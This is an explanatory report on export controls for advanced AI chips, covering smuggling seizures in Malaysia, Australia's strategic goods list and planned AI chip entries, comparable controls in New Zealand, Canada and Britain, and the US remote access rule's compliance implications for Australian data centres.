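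### Malaysia stops the shipment itself

Malaysia's 2025 permit rule for US AI chips covers transit and transshipment as well as ordinary exports, so it applies to servers that are only transferred between planes in Kuala Lumpur and never enter the Malaysian market. A fraud law like Singapore's could easily fail to cover those servers, because there may be nobody in Malaysia who bought them or promised a supplier to keep them there.

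On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected a shipment in the free trade zone at the country's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips. The servers were in transit between two Asian countries, which customs did not name. Their papers described them as electrical components, and nobody had obtained a permit, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Customs called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment to assist the investigation.

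Malaysian officials blamed a syndicate that they also suspect of four other smuggling attempts. In June they had seized 72 servers, worth 52.9 million ringgit, that were listed as "computer components" in the accompanying papers (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Evertiq's *Malaysia seizes AI servers in suspected chip smuggling network* (2026) puts the October shipment at 49.5 million ringgit, more than twice the June value per server. The later machines may have held newer chips.

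The syndicate evidently kept using Malaysia after the permit rule took effect, and even after it lost a large shipment in June. Customs can count only the servers it finds, so the number that pass through in unopened crates is unknown.

### What each approach can reach

| | Taiwan | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prosecutors must prove | An employee betrayed an employer, or someone forged documents | Someone dishonestly gave a supplier false information, or a later buyer had reason to suspect fraud | Someone moved a covered chip out of or through the country without the required permit |
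| Seizure at the border | Customs stopped 56 servers with false papers, but the law does not yet restrict AI chips bound for China | No reported seizure of servers in the Aperia case; police took control of a house and money | Customs seized 72 servers in June and 30 in October |
| Maximum penalty | Five years in prison on the charges brought | 20 years for fraud; ten years and S$500,000 per laundering charge | Prison and fines of millions of ringgit under the Strategic Trade Act |
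| Result by autumn 2026 | Nine people charged, no reported verdict | Five people and six companies charged, no reported verdict | Servers seized, no reported charges over the October shipment |

Singapore has the longest maximum sentences, but its prosecutors have the most to prove. They must establish what a buyer told a supplier years ago and compare it with what happened in other countries. In Malaysia, by contrast, an officer who finds an H100 server without a permit has good grounds to hold it that day, which keeps it from the buyer in China even if the police never find out who sent it.

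Malaysia's approach is better at keeping chips from a barred user, provided officers inspect enough cargo. It is weaker against the organisers, who can absorb the loss of a shipment and send another. Under Singapore's fraud charges, organisers risk long prison terms and the loss of any house they bought with the proceeds. A country could use both kinds of law to offset some of the weaknesses of each.

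### The same conduct in Australia

Australian prosecutors could probably bring a case like Singapore's. In New South Wales, dishonestly obtaining property by deception is fraud, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The statutory definition of deception includes deception about a person's intentions, so it covers a Sydney reseller that promises Super Micro it will keep 50 servers while planning to ship them to Shenzhen. Paying the full price is not a complete defence, because under the statute obtaining property can be dishonest even if the buyer is willing to pay. Victoria has a similar offence with the same maximum.

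The prosecution would still have to prove that the reseller meant to divert the servers when it made the promise. A company that bought the servers honestly and accepted a Chinese offer six months later would have broken its contract with the supplier, but would not have obtained them by deception. The main witnesses would also be in Taiwan or California, and Singapore's experience suggests they might be slow to help.

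If someone inside the supplier had helped, as prosecutors allege in Taiwan, they could also be charged under the Corporations Act, which makes it a crime for employees to use their position dishonestly to gain an advantage. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison. Forgery laws could cover an invented lease or false shipping papers.

False customs declarations are easier to prove, because officers can compare the exporter's form with what is in the crate. The Customs Act makes it an offence to give an officer a false or misleading statement, but the usual penalty is a fine, which would do little to deter someone making US$287,000 a server. The Act's forfeiture power is more useful. Goods become liable to forfeiture if a declaration about them is false, so an officer who found GPU servers in a crate declared as "computer components" could seize them even if they were not on Australia's control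 list.

Money-laundering law might reach further, because the federal Criminal Code covers the proceeds of serious offences against foreign law as well as Australian law. A wilful breach of US export controls carries up to 20 years in prison. The Code's wording suggests that someone in Melbourne who knowingly handled the profits of a diversion scheme could commit an Australian crime even if the diversion broke no Australian law, but no Australian case appears to have tested this on AI chips. A prosecutor would have to prove the American offence in an Australian court.

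All these offences except money laundering depend on a lie or a betrayal, and an exporter can sometimes avoid both. Suppose a trader buys used H100 servers from an Australian hosting company that asks no questions, then exports them to a buyer in Shenzhen, describing the servers accurately and naming the buyer on the export form. The trader has deceived neither the supplier nor customs, so the fraud and false declaration offences would not apply. To stop that sale, Australian officers would need a law requiring a permit to export the servers, which the government's planned chip controls are meant to provide.

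## Australia's export control list and the planned entries for AI chips

A trader who sells used H100 servers to a buyer in Shenzhen needs an Australian permit only if the servers are on the Defence and Strategic Goods List (DSGL), or if the government has used one of its powers over unlisted goods. The Minister for Defence makes the list under the Customs Act. No entry on it is aimed at AI chips, but an older entry for fast computers probably covers an eight-GPU H100 server, so the trader may already need a permit. That entry does not cover some newer servers that are much better at AI work.

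### How to read the list

The DSGL has more than 2,500 item codes in two parts, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *2024 Update to Defence and Strategic Goods List* (2024). Part 1, the Munitions List, covers firearms, explosives and items designed or modified for military use. Part 2 covers dual-use goods, software and technology. Part 1 takes up only about 30 of the list's 350 pages, according to the law firm Moulis Legal's *When privacy meets security*, so most of the list applies to companies that may never have dealt with the military.

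In a dual-use code such as 4A902, the 4 stands for computers, one of ten categories that run from 0 (nuclear materials) to 9 (aerospace). The A means a finished system, part or component. B would mean test or production equipment, C materials, D software and E technology. The 9 shows where the control came from. A 9 marks a "unilateral" Australian control and a 0 marks an entry from the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to two officials, de Ceuninck van Capelle and Khan (2026), in *The DSGL*. The last two digits distinguish the entry from its neighbours.

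Wassenaar is a group of countries that agree on which conventional arms and dual-use technologies to control. Three similar groups deal with nuclear material, missiles and drones, and chemical and biological weapons. Most of the DSGL comes from these four groups, but Australia adds some controls of its own, such as Munitions List entries ML901 to ML910 on firearms and explosives.

The regimes work by consensus, so any one member can block a change, as Russia can in Wassenaar. In the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2026), the Canadian government gives the consensus rule as a reason for slow updates. Canada, Australia and other partners have therefore begun to agree on chip controls outside the regimes, and each country then puts them into its own law. The 9 in 4A902 means that no regime requires the control, but several other countries have similar controls.

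### How an exporter gets a permit

The Customs (Prohibited Exports) Regulations 1958 prohibit exporting goods on the DSGL without permission. The Defence Minister can delegate the decision to officials, and in practice exporters apply to Defence Export Controls (DEC), an office in the Department of Defence. DEC assesses applications, issues permits and can later audit exporters, including by checking the end user.

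An exporter must first work out whether its product is on the list. *Technical Assessments Session* (de Ceuninck van Capelle and Liu, 2025), a DEC training session given by two technical assessors, uses a radio as an example. A radio designed around military signals belongs in Part 1. A commercial radio can still belong in Part 2 if it hops between frequencies in a certain way or uses encryption keys longer than 56 bits. A radio that meets none of the technical tests is not on the list, even though soldiers could use it. An exporter who is unsure can ask DEC for an assessment through its online portal.

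Since 2024, an exception has let exporters send most DSGL goods to the United States or the United Kingdom without a permit, but goods on a separate list of excluded technologies still need one (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). According to Australian Defence Magazine's *DEC retires Australian General Licence*, DEC stopped accepting applications for its general licence for low-risk exports on 13 February 2026, after use of the licence had fallen rapidly. Exporters to other countries therefore lost one way to reduce their paperwork.

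### What the 2024 list covers

The current list took effect on 1 September 2024. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) lists 278 changes from the 2021 version. Of these, 231 were editorial. Only 19 widened the controls, but several of those concern chips.

Entry 3A901 covers a type of chip that is built to work at extremely low temperatures and can help control a quantum computer. Two equipment entries cover dry-etching machines, which carve patterns into a wafer with gas or plasma, and certain electron microscopes that image finished chips and can help someone reconstruct a competitor's design. Entry 3D006 covers specialised software for designing complex chips, and 3E901 covers the know-how for "gate-all-around" transistors, which the most advanced factories now make.

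The list also gained an entry for quantum computers, 4A901. New Zealand's version starts at 34 working qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) with an error rate of one in 10,000 or lower, and covers larger machines at higher error rates. DEC judged in 2024 that no computer yet met Australia's thresholds. It said research below them should not be affected, but acknowledged that companies may well develop the controlled software and components before anyone builds a complete machine. An Australian quantum company could therefore need a permit for a component years before it has a computer to sell.

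### Which AI servers need a permit now

The entry that matters most for AI servers is 4A003, which has long covered fast computers. It uses a measure called adjusted peak performance (APP), which counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. Weather models and weapons simulations need that precision, but AI models mostly run at 16 bits or fewer. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2021* (2021) gives the formula:

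APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak 64-bit speed in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for a "vector processor" and 0.3 for anything else. NVIDIA's GPUs probably get 0.3, because they handle numbers in groups of 32 and the definition of a vector processor requires registers that hold at least 64. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 67 trillion operations at this precision, so an eight-GPU server scores:

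8 × 0.3 × 67 ≈ 161

Even with NVIDIA's lower figure of 34 trillion, which excludes the chip's units for multiplying matrices, the server would score about 82, above the 2024 list's limit of 70.

A single H100 scores about 20. The eight scores can be added only if the hardware lets the processors reach each other's memory without help from software. The fast links inside an eight-GPU server appear to allow this, but GPUs connected only through ordinary expansion slots may not qualify. Another part of 4A003 covers assemblies designed to be combined into a computer above the limit. This might include GPU modules shipped on their own, but an exporter would be wise to ask DEC.

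The 2024 amendment raised the limit from 29 to 70. An eight-GPU server with A100s, the H100's predecessor, scores about 47, so the change seems to have taken it out of this entry nearly two years after the United States restricted A100 sales to China. The newer B300 has very little 64-bit hardware, because NVIDIA used the space for low-precision AI calculations. The eight B300s in a server together perform only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second, for a score of 3. The B300 servers in the Taiwanese smuggling case could therefore have left Sydney without a permit under 4A003.

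A server might still be on the list because of its encryption, which falls under Category 5. But that category exempts many mass-market products, and encryption has little to do with the reasons for controlling AI chips.

### The April 2026 proposals

At a webinar on 23 April 2026, de Ceuninck van Capelle and Khan presented DEC's planned changes. Entries 3A902 and 4A902 would cover "integrated circuits and GPUs with AI applications". The first entry is for the chips, and the second is for computers and electronic assemblies that contain them. DEC marked the plans as still under review, and its slides included no performance threshold.

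The same package would add much more chipmaking equipment, including machines that deposit extremely thin layers of material on a wafer, masks for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, and the membranes that protect those masks from dust. Entries 3A903 and 3A904 would cover amplifiers and cooling systems for quantum computers. A university nanofabrication laboratory could own some of this equipment, and one participant asked whether universities would need permits for it. DEC replied that this would depend on the item, the activity and any exemption that applied.

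Defence Export Controls' *Defence and Strategic Goods List* (2026), a record of its answers to participants, gives a likely start for the new list within 12 to 18 months, or between April and October 2027. Before then, officials must finish the text, the minister must approve it and the government must register it. Either house of Parliament can still disallow the list after it is registered. The Federal Register of Legislation's page for the *Defence and Strategic Goods List 2024* (2024) shows that list as in force and no later version.

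### New Zealand, Canada and Britain

New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) added AI chips and the computers that contain them to its strategic goods list on 30 October 2025. MFAT's *New Zealand Strategic Goods List (NZSGL) 2025 Explanatory Statement of Amendments* (2025) lists these entries as 3A902 and 4A902, the same numbers Australia proposed six months later. In July 2026 New Zealand renumbered the chip entry as 3A901.a.16 and added controls on lithography and deposition equipment, according to MFAT's *New Zealand Strategic Goods List (NZSGL) July 2026 Explanatory Statement of Amendments* (2026).

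New Zealand and the United States both measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), and both calculate it without counting sparsity. MFAT's *New Zealand Strategic Goods List October 2025* (2025) includes a chip if its TPP is at least 6,000, or if its TPP is between 1,600 and 6,000 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The American equivalent of the 6,000 threshold is 4,800.

The table below applies New Zealand's test to four NVIDIA chips, and Australia's current 64-bit test to an eight-chip server built with each one. The scores are calculated from NVIDIA's published speeds.

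| Chip | TPP | On New Zealand's list? | APP of eight-GPU server (Australia's limit is 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | No, density is about 2.9 | About 2 |
| A100 | 4,992 | Yes, density is about 6.04 | About 47 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | Yes | About 161 |
| B300 | About 54,000 | Yes | About 3 |

The two tests give different results for the B300, which is by far the best of the four chips for AI. If Australia adopts a test close to New Zealand's, it will correct that mistake. The new test would only just cover the A100, because of its density.

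New Zealand's text also has a drafting error that Australia should avoid. A note exempts products not designed for data centres, but it cites "3A901.b", an entry for microwave equipment. MFAT presumably meant to cite the density test. If so, the note would not exempt NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card, because its TPP of about 6,700 exceeds the separate 6,000 threshold. An Auckland shop that posts one to an overseas customer would then seem to need a permit. The shop would not need one if MFAT meant the exemption to cover the whole chip entry.

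Canada proposed similar controls on 25 April 2026, two days after DEC's webinar. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Canada updates guide to export controls and proposes expanded export controls* puts the proposed threshold at a TPP of 6,000 or more, which on its own would not cover the A100. Exports to the United States would not need a permit. The Canadian government expects as many as 40 countries to adopt consistent controls, and notes that the European Commission published its own draft for the EU's 27 members in September 2025.

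Britain added a national entry for electronics, PL9013, in 2024. According to the *Amendments to the Export Control Order 2008*, it applies to exports to any destination and begins with low-temperature chips like those in Australia's 3A901. PL9013 is therefore closer to Australia's quantum controls than to its planned AI entries. But British rules on AI chips matter to Australia, because a server can normally go from Sydney to London without an Australian permit. If Australia lists AI chips and keeps that exception, it will rely on British officials to stop the server from being sent on to China.

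### Powers over goods that are not on the list

Until the new entries take effect, two laws could block the export of a server that is not on the DSGL. Under section 112BA of the Customs Act, the Defence Minister can issue a notice prohibiting someone from exporting particular goods to a particular place or person. The minister must suspect that the goods may be for a military end use that would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. The Weapons of Mass Destruction (Prevention of Proliferation) Act 1995 covers goods and services that could help a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. It puts more of the burden on exporters, who can break the law by supplying goods or services when they have good reason to suspect such a use.

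If DEC learned that a B300 server ordered by a Hong Kong trading company was really for a Chinese military laboratory, the minister could use section 112BA to stop the sale. If the laboratory designed nuclear warheads, the 1995 Act could also apply, and an exporter who suspected this should not wait for a notice.

These powers would do much less to stop a sale to an ordinary Chinese technology company that wants the server to train a chatbot. US rules restrict that sale because of the chip's performance and the buyer's nationality. In Australia, the minister would need some reason to connect the company with a military use, and many Chinese AI companies could plausibly deny any such connection. The minister also has to learn of the sale before the server leaves, and an exporter that believes its goods are unlisted has little reason to contact DEC. Section 112BA could be very useful if the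 United States shared intelligence about a suspicious buyer, but it is a poor way to find such buyers.

### Selling used servers to Malaysia

Suppose a Sydney hosting company is replacing 20 eight-GPU A100 servers, and a company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, offers to buy the old ones. The DSGL covers used goods as well as new ones, so the servers' age makes no difference.

At present the sale probably needs no Australian permit, because each server scores about 47, below the limit of 70. The company can export the servers unless their encryption puts them on the list or the minister has issued a notice. US law is stricter, and BIS now requires a licence to send chips with a TPP above 4,800, such as the A100, to Malaysia. The Sydney company could therefore break US law while complying with Australian law, and the Border Force would have no Australian permit to check.

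A customs broker would normally lodge the export declaration, which includes a code from the Australian Harmonized Export Commodity Classification (AHECC). These codes exist largely for trade statistics. At the April webinar someone asked which codes DEC screens, so that brokers could warn exporters. DEC answered that AHECC codes and the DSGL serve different purposes, and that there is no official list of codes that should trigger a DSGL check. A GPU server and an office computer come under the same broad customs heading, so the broker will not spot a problem from the code.

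DEC could publish a short list of codes to check, but the codes alone would flag a huge number of harmless computers. Checking the declared value as well would work better, because few ordinary computers cost several hundred thousand dollars each. Both checks would still depend on the exporter describing the goods honestly. The Malaysian seizures show that smugglers often don't, but a warning from the broker would help the Sydney company, which may not know the rules.

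If the new entries follow New Zealand's test, the company will need an Australian permit for the same sale, because the A100's density is slightly above 5.92. It will have to tell DEC who is buying the servers and what they are for. DEC could refuse, or grant the permit and later check that the buyer in Johor still has the machines. If Australia chooses a single threshold of 6,000 instead, the company could still export the A100s without a permit.

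With H100 servers, the company probably needs a permit already, but to know that, it has to calculate the 64-bit score and decide whether the GPUs share memory in the required sense. Under the new entries, it could look up the chip's TPP instead, which is much easier for a small reseller to get right.

The permit would not cover what happened to the servers after they reached Malaysia. If the buyer sent them to China six months later, Malaysian and American law would apply to that shipment. DEC would at least have a record of who received them, which Australian officials probably lack now. The record would be more useful if the application included serial numbers, because DEC could then match a server found in Shanghai to a sale from Sydney.

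### Objections from exporters

Australian quantum companies have complained most publicly about the controls. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is threatening quantum founders with 10 years in jail* (2024) criticised the government for attaching harsh criminal penalties to machines that did not yet exist. DEC replied that the thresholds were far enough ahead of current machines not to affect ordinary research. The 2024 list also exempts "fundamental research", meaning basic or applied research that scientists intend to publish and that is under no security restriction. This should protect most university work, but it helps start-ups less because investors usually want them to keep their best designs secret.

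Export controls on AI chips could stop a country from becoming a transit point, and the paperwork, which is the more likely objection to them, is a small burden by comparison. The Canadian government expects its whole package to produce only 15 extra permit applications in the first year, and 22 a year by the tenth. It estimates that each application will take half an hour and cost C$18.91. It aims to decide simple cases within ten business days and typically refuses fewer than 1% of applications.

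But the estimate assumes that most of the newly listed items, including advanced processors and computers, are "not currently produced, manufactured, or used in Canada". That is hard to believe, since Canadian data centres already run AI chips. The Australian government used similar reasoning in 2024 when it said that several new chip controls would have minimal impact because Australia had few producers or exporters. This makes sense for etching machines, but Australia has many GPUs even though it makes none. Their owners will have to send faulty ones abroad for repair and will eventually want to sell them. Sending a GPU to a repair centre in Taiwan or Singapore is an export like any other. DEC could give data centre operators one permit for all their repairs over a year or two, provided they report what they send and what comes back.

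New Zealand's exporters object to controls that continue after a sale. The industry group ExportNZ (2026) told MFAT that it did not support the ministry's preferred option for goods and technology already supplied from New Zealand, and asked for a "reasonable regime" developed with industry. Their concern about the burden is reasonable, because a small company may have no idea what a foreign customer did with a product three years ago. But with AI chips, diversion often happens at resale. A compromise might be to apply such duties only to large quantities of the most powerful chips, whose sellers can more easily keep in touch with the buyer.

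ExportNZ also supports permit-free trade with Australia. For AI chips, this would be safest once both countries have similar entries on their export control lists, since a smuggler could otherwise send servers through the country with the weaker list.

Some Canadian companies and researchers worried more about having no controls. They warned that American suppliers might be unable to sell to Canada unless it adopted rules like the ones proposed. Australian data centres could face the same problem. They can still buy most American AI chips without a US licence, and a few dozen permit applications a year would be a small burden in return for keeping that access.

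## The US remote access rule and Australian data centres

An exporter needs an Australian permit to send a listed server overseas, but nobody needs approval from Defence Export Controls when a customer in Shenzhen rents the same server in Sydney over the internet. US law had a similar gap until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of it with a rule that applies to data centres everywhere, including Australia.

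### Why renting escaped the controls

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about its regulations, concluding that the regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network. It took the same position in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS treated shipping hardware abroad, sending software abroad and letting foreigners download software as exports. A foreign customer who only ran programs on someone else's machine had received nothing that the regulations controlled.

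That did little harm while the main worry was that a foreign army would obtain the machine itself. But AI chip customers mostly want the trained model, which they can get just as well by renting chips as by buying them.

Chinese companies evidently valued this option. A week before the rule took effect, The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reported that some were contacting overseas data centres to reserve NVIDIA chips because they expected new US restrictions. The story relies on three unnamed people and gives no figures for how many chips the companies wanted or were already using.

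### How the rule works

BIS put a condition on the chips rather than declaring that renting out a computer is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers covered chips or servers now needs a US licence if they know that a data centre will use the hardware to provide a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include Russia, Iran and China (with Hong Kong). The rule applies wherever the data centre is.

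The test is what the seller knows at the time of the transaction. As elsewhere in US export law, deliberately avoiding the facts is no excuse. A distributor that sells 200 servers to a Melbourne cloud company would have trouble claiming ignorance if the cloud company's website advertises to AI laboratories in Beijing.

The licence requirement applies when access exceeds a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, summed across all the chips involved, whether they are in one data centre or several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

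The rule also covers changes of use after the servers arrive, so an operator cannot avoid it by waiting until then to sign up a Chinese customer. US regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use, so a server can be legally "transferred" without being moved. The owner or operator then needs the licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. BIS decides applications case by case.

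The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. BIS considers these a smaller threat to national security. The exception should help Chinese shopping and video apps that have many users abroad, but it will be hard to check because the same GPU can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night.

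Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The licence must be granted by then, so an operator that applies in January could miss the deadline if BIS is slow. Those that continue without a licence after that date face "future export restrictions", and an operator that cannot buy new American chips will not stay competitive for long. A separate 30-day grace period covers some shipments already on their way.

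This is an interim final rule, so it is binding while BIS collects comments, which close on 19 January 2027. BIS could therefore change the threshold or the definition of linked data centres after Australian operators have reorganised their business around them.

### How many chips it takes

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a customer passes the threshold with about 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

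The number varies a lot with the type of chip.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Eight-GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 | About 15,800 | About 760 | 95 |
| B300 | About 54,000 | About 223 | 28 |

Ninety-five H100 servers draw about a megawatt before cooling, a small share of a large data centre's power. The newest hardware takes up even less room. Based on NVIDIA's published speeds, a GB300 rack like the one found in Shanghai has a TPP of about 4.3 million, so three racks are enough to match the 95 servers.

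The threshold still allows a customer a useful amount of computing power. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. A customer renting 750 H100s around the clock would use that many GPU-hours in just over five months. The rule limits how much computing power a customer can have at once, but does not seem to limit for how long. A customer willing to wait could therefore train a capable model without anyone needing a licence, though probably not one that competes with the leading models of 2026.

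### An operator with sites in Sydney and Melbourne

Suppose an Australian cloud company has 1,000 H100s in Sydney and 800 in Melbourne. One customer is a Melbourne software firm with 30 local employees. Its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou, in eastern China. The firm rents 400 GPUs in Sydney and 450 in Melbourne:

Sydney: 400 × 15,800 = 6,320,000

Melbourne: 450 × 15,800 = 7,110,000

Together: 13,430,000

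Neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but together they do, so the operator needs a licence if the sites are linked. They very probably are linked if the operator's software sends the customer's jobs to whichever city has free GPUs and keeps the same data in both. They probably aren't if the customer logs in to each site separately and the two share only a billing system. The operator would need legal advice on the many arrangements in between, such as a Sydney site that keeps its backups in Melbourne.

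Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to such customers from the rest. Here, limiting the customer to 750 GPUs would be simpler and would bring the total down to 11,850,000. The operator would lose this customer's rent on 100 GPUs but could offer them to someone else.

The operator would then have to keep tracking the total. If it replaced those 750 H100s with 750 B300s, the total would rise to about 40 million TPP, over three times the threshold. The contract should therefore set the limit in TPP rather than as a number of GPUs.

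If an operator has a second Chinese-owned customer, it is unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to both combined. In describing the control, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to computing power for "companies". Two unrelated customers with 500 H100s each would be under a separate limit but over a combined one. A cautious operator will count their chips together until BIS confirms that this is unnecessary.

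The recommender exception could also change the result. If 150 of the original 850 GPUs were used only to recommend products in the parent's shopping app, and the operator could exclude them, the other 700 would come to about 11 million. The operator should ask BIS before excluding them, and would need some evidence of how they were used.

### What changes for Australia

The data centre control applies in both Australia and Malaysia. BIS also began to require a licence for the chips themselves in five countries, including Malaysia but not Australia. An Australian-owned company can therefore still import 1,000 H100s for Australian customers without a licence.

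The US Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. There is no sign that Australia will be added. It is now in one of the most trusted country groups, but a case like Megaspeed's in Sydney could quickly change that.

Australian companies face more trouble if they expand into Southeast Asia. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. Australian companies have no such exemption. For example, an Australian cloud company would need a licence to get H100s for a data centre in Johor, while Amazon would not if the exporter met the reporting requirements.

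The November rule also removed most of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but left it in the regulations. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the announcement counted as a rule, so it could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. For 18 months, companies selling chips to Australia had relied on a press release of doubtful legal effect to disregard part of the regulations, and the repeal ends that doubt.

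The repeal also removed a control on model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. US rules now limit how many chips a Chinese company can rent in Sydney, but they no longer contain a specific entry for the weights of a model that the company trains on those chips and transfers to China.

### Chips sold to Chinese subsidiaries

A Chinese company can also buy its own servers and put them in a rented hall in Australia. A control dating from November 2023 then requires the seller to have a licence because of who owns the buyer. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, gives the example of a cloud provider that is located abroad but headquartered in China.

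The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed with it. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, confirmed that the requirement had not lapsed.

A distributor needs a licence to sell even one H100 to the Sydney subsidiary of a Chinese group, but an Australian operator can rent that subsidiary several hundred H100s without a licence. An operator that helps a Chinese customer buy its own servers can easily overlook the licence requirement for sales if it remembers only the remote access threshold of 12,000,000.

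BIS added that, until further notice, the guidance did not require "bona fide" data centre operators to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips. But Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, point out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators" or say when it would issue further guidance. An operator should not treat BIS's statement as permission to keep serving a customer above the new threshold, because the November rule has its own 90-day deadline.

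### Checking the customer

BIS expects data centres to conduct "robust due diligence" on their customers' direct and indirect owners. An operator can begin by adding up the TPP of its own chips. If the total across all its linked sites is below 12,000,000, it cannot provide that much to anyone, and a short record of the calculation may be most of what it needs. Larger operators can concentrate on customers who rent a lot, as long as they can tell when several small accounts belong to the same group.

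**Ownership.** A company extract from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission normally lists the ultimate holding company, if there is one. It costs little and would probably expose the Melbourne firm in the example. But the company supplies the information itself, and the extract may show only a trust or a nominee shareholder. For a large order, the operator should ask for a signed ownership chart and compare it with company registers in the countries concerned. Registers are less useful for finding the real headquarters, because a laboratory that has moved its registered office from Shenzhen to Singapore may still have its executives in Shenzhen.

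The licence requirement depends on the customer's headquarters and parent company. A minority Chinese shareholder does not in itself trigger it, but the operator is supposed to know about any such shareholder. The operator has no similar reason to ask about the nationality of the customer's staff, and an Australian operator that turned a business away because its engineers were born in China could breach the Racial Discrimination Act.

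Many customers are resellers, which rent GPUs in bulk and rent them out again. The rule covers indirect access, so an operator that supplies 1,000 H100s to a Singapore reseller needs to know who uses the chips. The reseller may refuse to give the operator a list of its customers, because the operator could poach them. It could instead certify the combined total processing performance (TPP) it provides to companies with Chinese parents, and let an outside auditor check the figure. If the reseller won't agree to that either, the operator should supply it with fewer than 760 H100s.

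Cloud companies already record which account used which machine and for how long, because they bill for it. They can add each machine's TPP to these records and keep a running total for every group of related customers. Watching the highest total would be safest, since a customer that averages 400 GPUs over a month may use 900 at weekends. None of this requires reading the customer's data. Login addresses can help a little, but a user in Beijing can make a connection appear to come from Brisbane.

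A customer's ownership can change after it signs a contract, so the contract should require prompt notice of a new parent or headquarters. It should also forbid resale without consent, set a TPP limit, and let the operator suspend service if the customer exceeds that limit or stops answering questions. Without a right to suspend, the operator might have to choose between breaching its contract and breaking US export law. Operators with long contracts signed before November will have to renegotiate some of them.

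The checks fall mainly on whoever controls access to the GPUs. A landlord that only provides power and cooling cannot see the accounts on its tenants' machines, so it would have to rely on assurances in the lease.

### Whether Australian law requires these checks

No Australian law appears to require a cloud company to find out who ultimately owns a customer simply because that customer rents a large number of AI chips, although several laws come close.

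The anti-money-laundering checks that banks must make apply only to listed services, which do not include renting out computers. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act requires many data centres to report who owns and controls them and to manage risks to their operations. The Act addresses threats to the data centre rather than what the customer might do with it, which is the subject of the US rule.

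Sanctions law has more effect. Australian companies must not provide assets to people and organisations on the government's sanctions list, or certain services to sanctioned countries. A company accused of a breach has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence, so a sensible cloud operator screens its customers' names. But most Chinese AI companies are not on the list, and an operator could complete these checks without noticing that a customer's parent company is in China. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Act also covers services, but only those linked to a weapons programme.

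The operator in the example could therefore provide 850 H100s to the Melbourne firm, break US law and probably commit no Australian offence. Australian officials would have no clear reason to ask for the operator's records. The government could fairly easily give them one by requiring large operators to identify the ultimate parent of any customer using more than a set amount of TPP, and to keep that information for several years. Operators would be collecting it for BIS anyway. The government would learn who is using the country's largest computers, and could cite the requirement if the US accused it of tolerating evasion.

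### Objections to the rule

The cost of compliance will weigh most heavily on small operators. Microsoft and Amazon already have export control lawyers and software that tracks every account. A Brisbane company with 1,500 GPUs may have neither, and a single Chinese-owned customer could force it to hire an American law firm. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) argues that the Commerce Department has been emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. This adds to the burden, especially for small operators, which have the most questions and the least money for legal advice.

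Companies also cannot be sure how BIS will treat what they did before November. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects as "significant but contestable". An operator that rented GPUs to a Chinese company in 2025 may have relied in good faith on the position BIS had taken since 2009. If BIS now treats such rentals as violations, it will punish companies for relying on its advice, and others will have less reason to trust its future advisory opinions.

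The rule's unusual origin could make "linked" harder to interpret, because the officials who must explain the word may not be the ones who chose it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

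The rule also raises a question of principle for Australians. The Australian Parliament had no say in it, yet it can prohibit a Sydney company from serving a lawful customer in Melbourne with machines the company has owned for years. The Australian government could reasonably ask for something in return for operators' compliance, such as faster licences for those that meet an Australian standard for customer checks.

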